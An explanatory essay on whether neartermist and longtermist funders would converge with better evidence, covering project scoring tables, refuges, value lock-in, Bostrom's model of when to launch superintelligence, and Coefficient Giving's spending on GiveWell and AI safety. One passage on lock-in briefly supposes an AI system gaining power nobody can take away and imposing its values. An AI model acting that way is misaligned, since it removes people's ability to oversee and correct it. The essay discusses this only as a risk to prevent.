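| Indoor air cleaning | Medium | 5 | 6 |
| AI safety testing | Medium | 12 | 30 |
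| Refuges | Weak | 1 | 40 |

Each side picks the project with the highest score among those that pass.

| Evidence demanded | Projects that pass | Neartermist's choice | Longtermist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Nets only | Nets | Nets |
| Medium | All except refuges | AI safety testing | AI safety testing |
| Weak | All four | AI safety testing | Refuges |
| None | All four | AI safety testing | Refuges |

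On these scores the prediction is correct, since the two sides agree at the upper two levels and disagree at the lower two. But the agreement at the medium level depends on AI safety testing scoring 12 for people alive now. If it scored 6, the neartermist would choose nets at every level, and the two sides would agree only at the top level. Either score could be right, since the earlier estimates of the cost of saving a present life through AI work ranged from $370 to $14,000.

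The agreement at the very top has a different weakness. Only one project is left, so the two sides would agree on it whatever they valued. Lewis's statistics show the same effect in a longer list. Removing 98 of the 100 options at random would raise the chance that both sides had the same favourite from 11% to 67%, without anyone learning anything or changing their mind.

One test of whether the two sides really agree is what they would fund if the missing evidence arrived. If researchers produced very strong evidence for all four projects, the longtermist would drop the nets and pay for refuges. In this example, then, a higher evidence bar brings the two sides together only while that evidence is missing. The agreement on AI safety testing is somewhat better, because each side values the project highly by its own standard, but it too ends once refuges have enough evidence to compete.

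What the evidence measures also matters, since trials of mosquito nets don't measure their long-run effects. One commenter on Hilton's post observed that the trials most exciting to longtermists would probably measure different outcomes from the trials that interest neartermists. A longtermist who demanded very strong evidence of long-run benefit would therefore find no intervention that qualified, and would not agree with the neartermist about nets.

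Even a longtermist who agreed to fund nets might prefer to save most of the money. Nets score 2 for the long run and refuges score 40, so it could be worth waiting years for better evidence about refuges, or paying for research to get it. The two sides would then agree on which project to fund but not on how much to spend.

Under the very strong bar, the neartermist also loses value, giving up a project worth 12 for one worth 10. A commenter doubted that anything could fully meet such a standard, and the reply was that in practice the bar is indeed "too high to get much done".

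### What perfect evidence would leave open

Now suppose researchers knew exactly what every project would do. The two sides would still disagree about some of them.

Refuges are the simplest case. Imagine one that costs $1 billion and would certainly keep 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening. It saves 100 present lives in expectation, at $10 million each, while the best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000. Someone who counts only people alive now should reject it. A longtermist also counts everyone who might descend from the survivors, and could reasonably think it a bargain. Some refuges are partial exceptions, such as an island country whose preparations would protect its whole population and give humanity a place to recover.

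The post *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism* gives another case, lock-in, in which bad values become permanent, perhaps because a totalitarian government or an AI system gains power that nobody can take away. Commenters replied that neartermists also have good reasons to prevent this, because living people would suffer under the tyranny and because stopping an AI system from imposing its values is much the same task as keeping it under control.

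That covers many cases, but the two sides would still weigh them very differently, because a neartermist counts a few decades of tyranny and a longtermist may count millions of years. They would disagree most about a lock-in that suits people alive now. For example, the present-people view gives no reason to stop a comfortable society from fixing its laws forever in a way that harms only people born centuries later.

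One commenter argued that people need to care only as far ahead as their grandchildren or great-grandchildren to support most current longtermist projects. If so, a neartermist who cares about the next few generations may agree with longtermists about most existing work, and disagree mainly about projects that few people fund so far.

Some longtermists care most about preventing suffering on a vast scale in the far future. *No, longtermism is not redundant* argues that such suffering is very unlikely to affect anyone in the near future, so work to prevent it has no near-term benefit and would not become a near-term priority even with perfect evidence.

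### When to launch superintelligence

The sharpest disagreement may be about when to build AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because nearly all of these people will die within several decades unless medicine improves enormously.

His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and people die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives them about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy if the chance of disaster *x* satisfies:

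(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

A high threshold doesn't mean that launching at once is best, because safety research could reduce the danger first. Let *P* be the chance that a launch today kills everyone, and let safety research reduce it continuously at a rate *k* a year. Waiting a year makes the launch safer, which is worth *kP* × 1,400 years of life to each person, and it also gives them that year. But 1 person in 40 dies while waiting and loses the chance of a long life. The best time to launch is when the gain from waiting equals the loss:

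*kP* × 1,400 + 1 = (1 ÷ 40) × (1 − *P*) × 1,400

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105, and solving for *P* gives about 19%. People who want to maximise their own expected years of life should then launch superintelligence while it still has almost a one-in-five chance of killing them all.

A longtermist would wait much longer. Ordinary deaths hardly affect the size of the far future, so the main danger of waiting is that some other catastrophe destroys humanity in the meantime. If that risk is 0.1% a year, and we ignore the small share of the future lost by starting later, the best time to launch is when the yearly fall in AI risk equals the yearly risk of another catastrophe:

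*kP* = 0.001 × (1 − *P*)

With the same 10% rate of progress, this gives a *P* of about 0.9%. The next table compares Bostrom's results for people alive now with the waiting times this rule implies.

| Chance of disaster if launched today | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for a longtermist |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
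| 80% | 13.8 years | 42 years |

In this model, both sides know the risk and the rate of progress exactly, so their disagreement isn't about evidence. They would still agree about safety research, since faster progress helps both. If the initial risk was 20% and research halved the remaining risk each year, people alive now should wait 2.6 years and a longtermist about 7. The gap would shrink from 28 years to less than five.

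People alive now would also disagree with one another. Under the same rule, someone with 10 years left should accept a 48% risk at launch, while someone with 60 years left should accept only 13%. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch. People who care less about distant years should often be more willing to wait. For example, with no safety progress and a 50% risk, launching immediately is best under his basic model, but never launching is best if future years are discounted by 3% a year.

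In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work and doesn't claim that ethics concerns only people alive now. In 2003 he argued that very long delays could be right if future generations count.

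In his essay *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom objects that most people don't simply want to maximise their own years of life. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. If he is right about what people want, real neartermists are closer to longtermists than the model suggests, because many of them want humanity to continue after they die.

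The two sides may also agree about what to do for now. Someone who cares only about people alive today, puts the risk at 50% and expects moderate progress in safety should want a delay of about nine years. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. Both sides could support a much longer pause than that, and would disagree only about when to end it.

### One funder with several standards

Coefficient Giving is a useful practical test because it funds both long-term and near-term work. It divides its money among four "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it, rather than applying one evidence bar to everything. Under its global health worldview, it favours measurable gains and good feedback. Under another it aims to prevent global catastrophes, under a third to speed up scientific and technological progress, and under a fourth it includes the welfare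 of animals.

Better evidence probably won't produce agreement among near-term priorities. How factory farming reforms rank against health programmes, for example, depends almost entirely on a moral assumption that no trial can test. The reforms could look far more cost-effective if animal suffering matters even a little, but they are worthless if it doesn't matter at all.

Spreading money among worldviews also has practical advantages. The best opportunities in each area are limited, so a funder that put everything into one area would fund weak projects there while good ones elsewhere went unfunded. In a letter published in March 2026, Coefficient Giving said it tries to make the last dollar spent in each area do about the same amount of good, but still faces some choices that are better by one worldview and worse by another.

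In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell had directed $427 million from all its donors in 2025 (GiveWell, 2026). The July announcement described the increase as a one-off surge, but on 30 November Reid (2026) announced another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, bringing the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion.

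AI spending has grown just as sharply. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Biosecurity grants rose from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

The similar totals for GiveWell and AI don't mean that the two areas now meet the same standard of evidence. GiveWell's grants mostly pay for health programmes with measurable benefits. The AI team approved an initial $10 million for an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it. That may have been a very good grant, but 12 days was too short to test the idea.

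The strength of the evidence also played only a small part in the increase for GiveWell. The July announcement mentions GiveWell's stronger feedback loops near the end of its reasons. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, considered GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants a modestly valuable way to diversify. Otis Reid, who wrote the November announcement, thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounted for the stronger evidence. If Reid gave it no extra weight, a higher evidence bar can hardly explain the increase.

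The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the next few years, both from its largest funder, Good Ventures, and from others. As more donors fund similar programmes, they will use up the cheapest opportunities first, and saving a life will cost more. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums well. Coefficient Giving therefore halved its bar for cost-effectiveness, so a health grant now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for $100.

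Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving thinks that such AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that there is less need for global health charity. Money saved for later would then do less good.

Suppose a donor can save a life for $5,000 today or invest the money for ten years. At 5% growth a year, the $5,000 becomes about $8,100, enough to save 1.6 lives at today's price. If there is a 50% chance that AI has ended the need for such giving by then, waiting saves only 0.8 lives in expectation. Giving now is better whenever that chance is above about 39%. If extra donors have pushed the price of saving a life up to $8,100 by then, waiting gains nothing even without AI.

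The AI team is in a hurry because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, after which it may no longer be able to help. It wants to finish as much safety work as possible before then. The same forecast makes the other team hurry for a different reason, which is that its work may no longer be needed. The two teams therefore agree about when to spend but not about what to fund.

The two areas also share a source of money. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Coefficient Giving has also promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to fund mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).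 Spending on both areas can therefore rise and fall together, even if the people in charge of them disagree.

The two sets of priorities have moved somewhat closer in the problems they address. The global health team has asked for proposals on how transformative AI could affect health and incomes, especially in poorer countries. Mousa, who wrote the call for proposals, suggests that AI might design new drugs much faster without speeding up clinical trials, which would make it worth building trial capacity in poor countries now. AI could also take over work that poor countries sell abroad, leaving their governments with less to spend on health.

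Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the call's budget at $10 million to $30 million, or 1% to 3% of that year's commitment to GiveWell. A longtermist might support some of the same research, but the call's standards for judging it are neartermist. Mousa says the main questions are still who benefits, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative.
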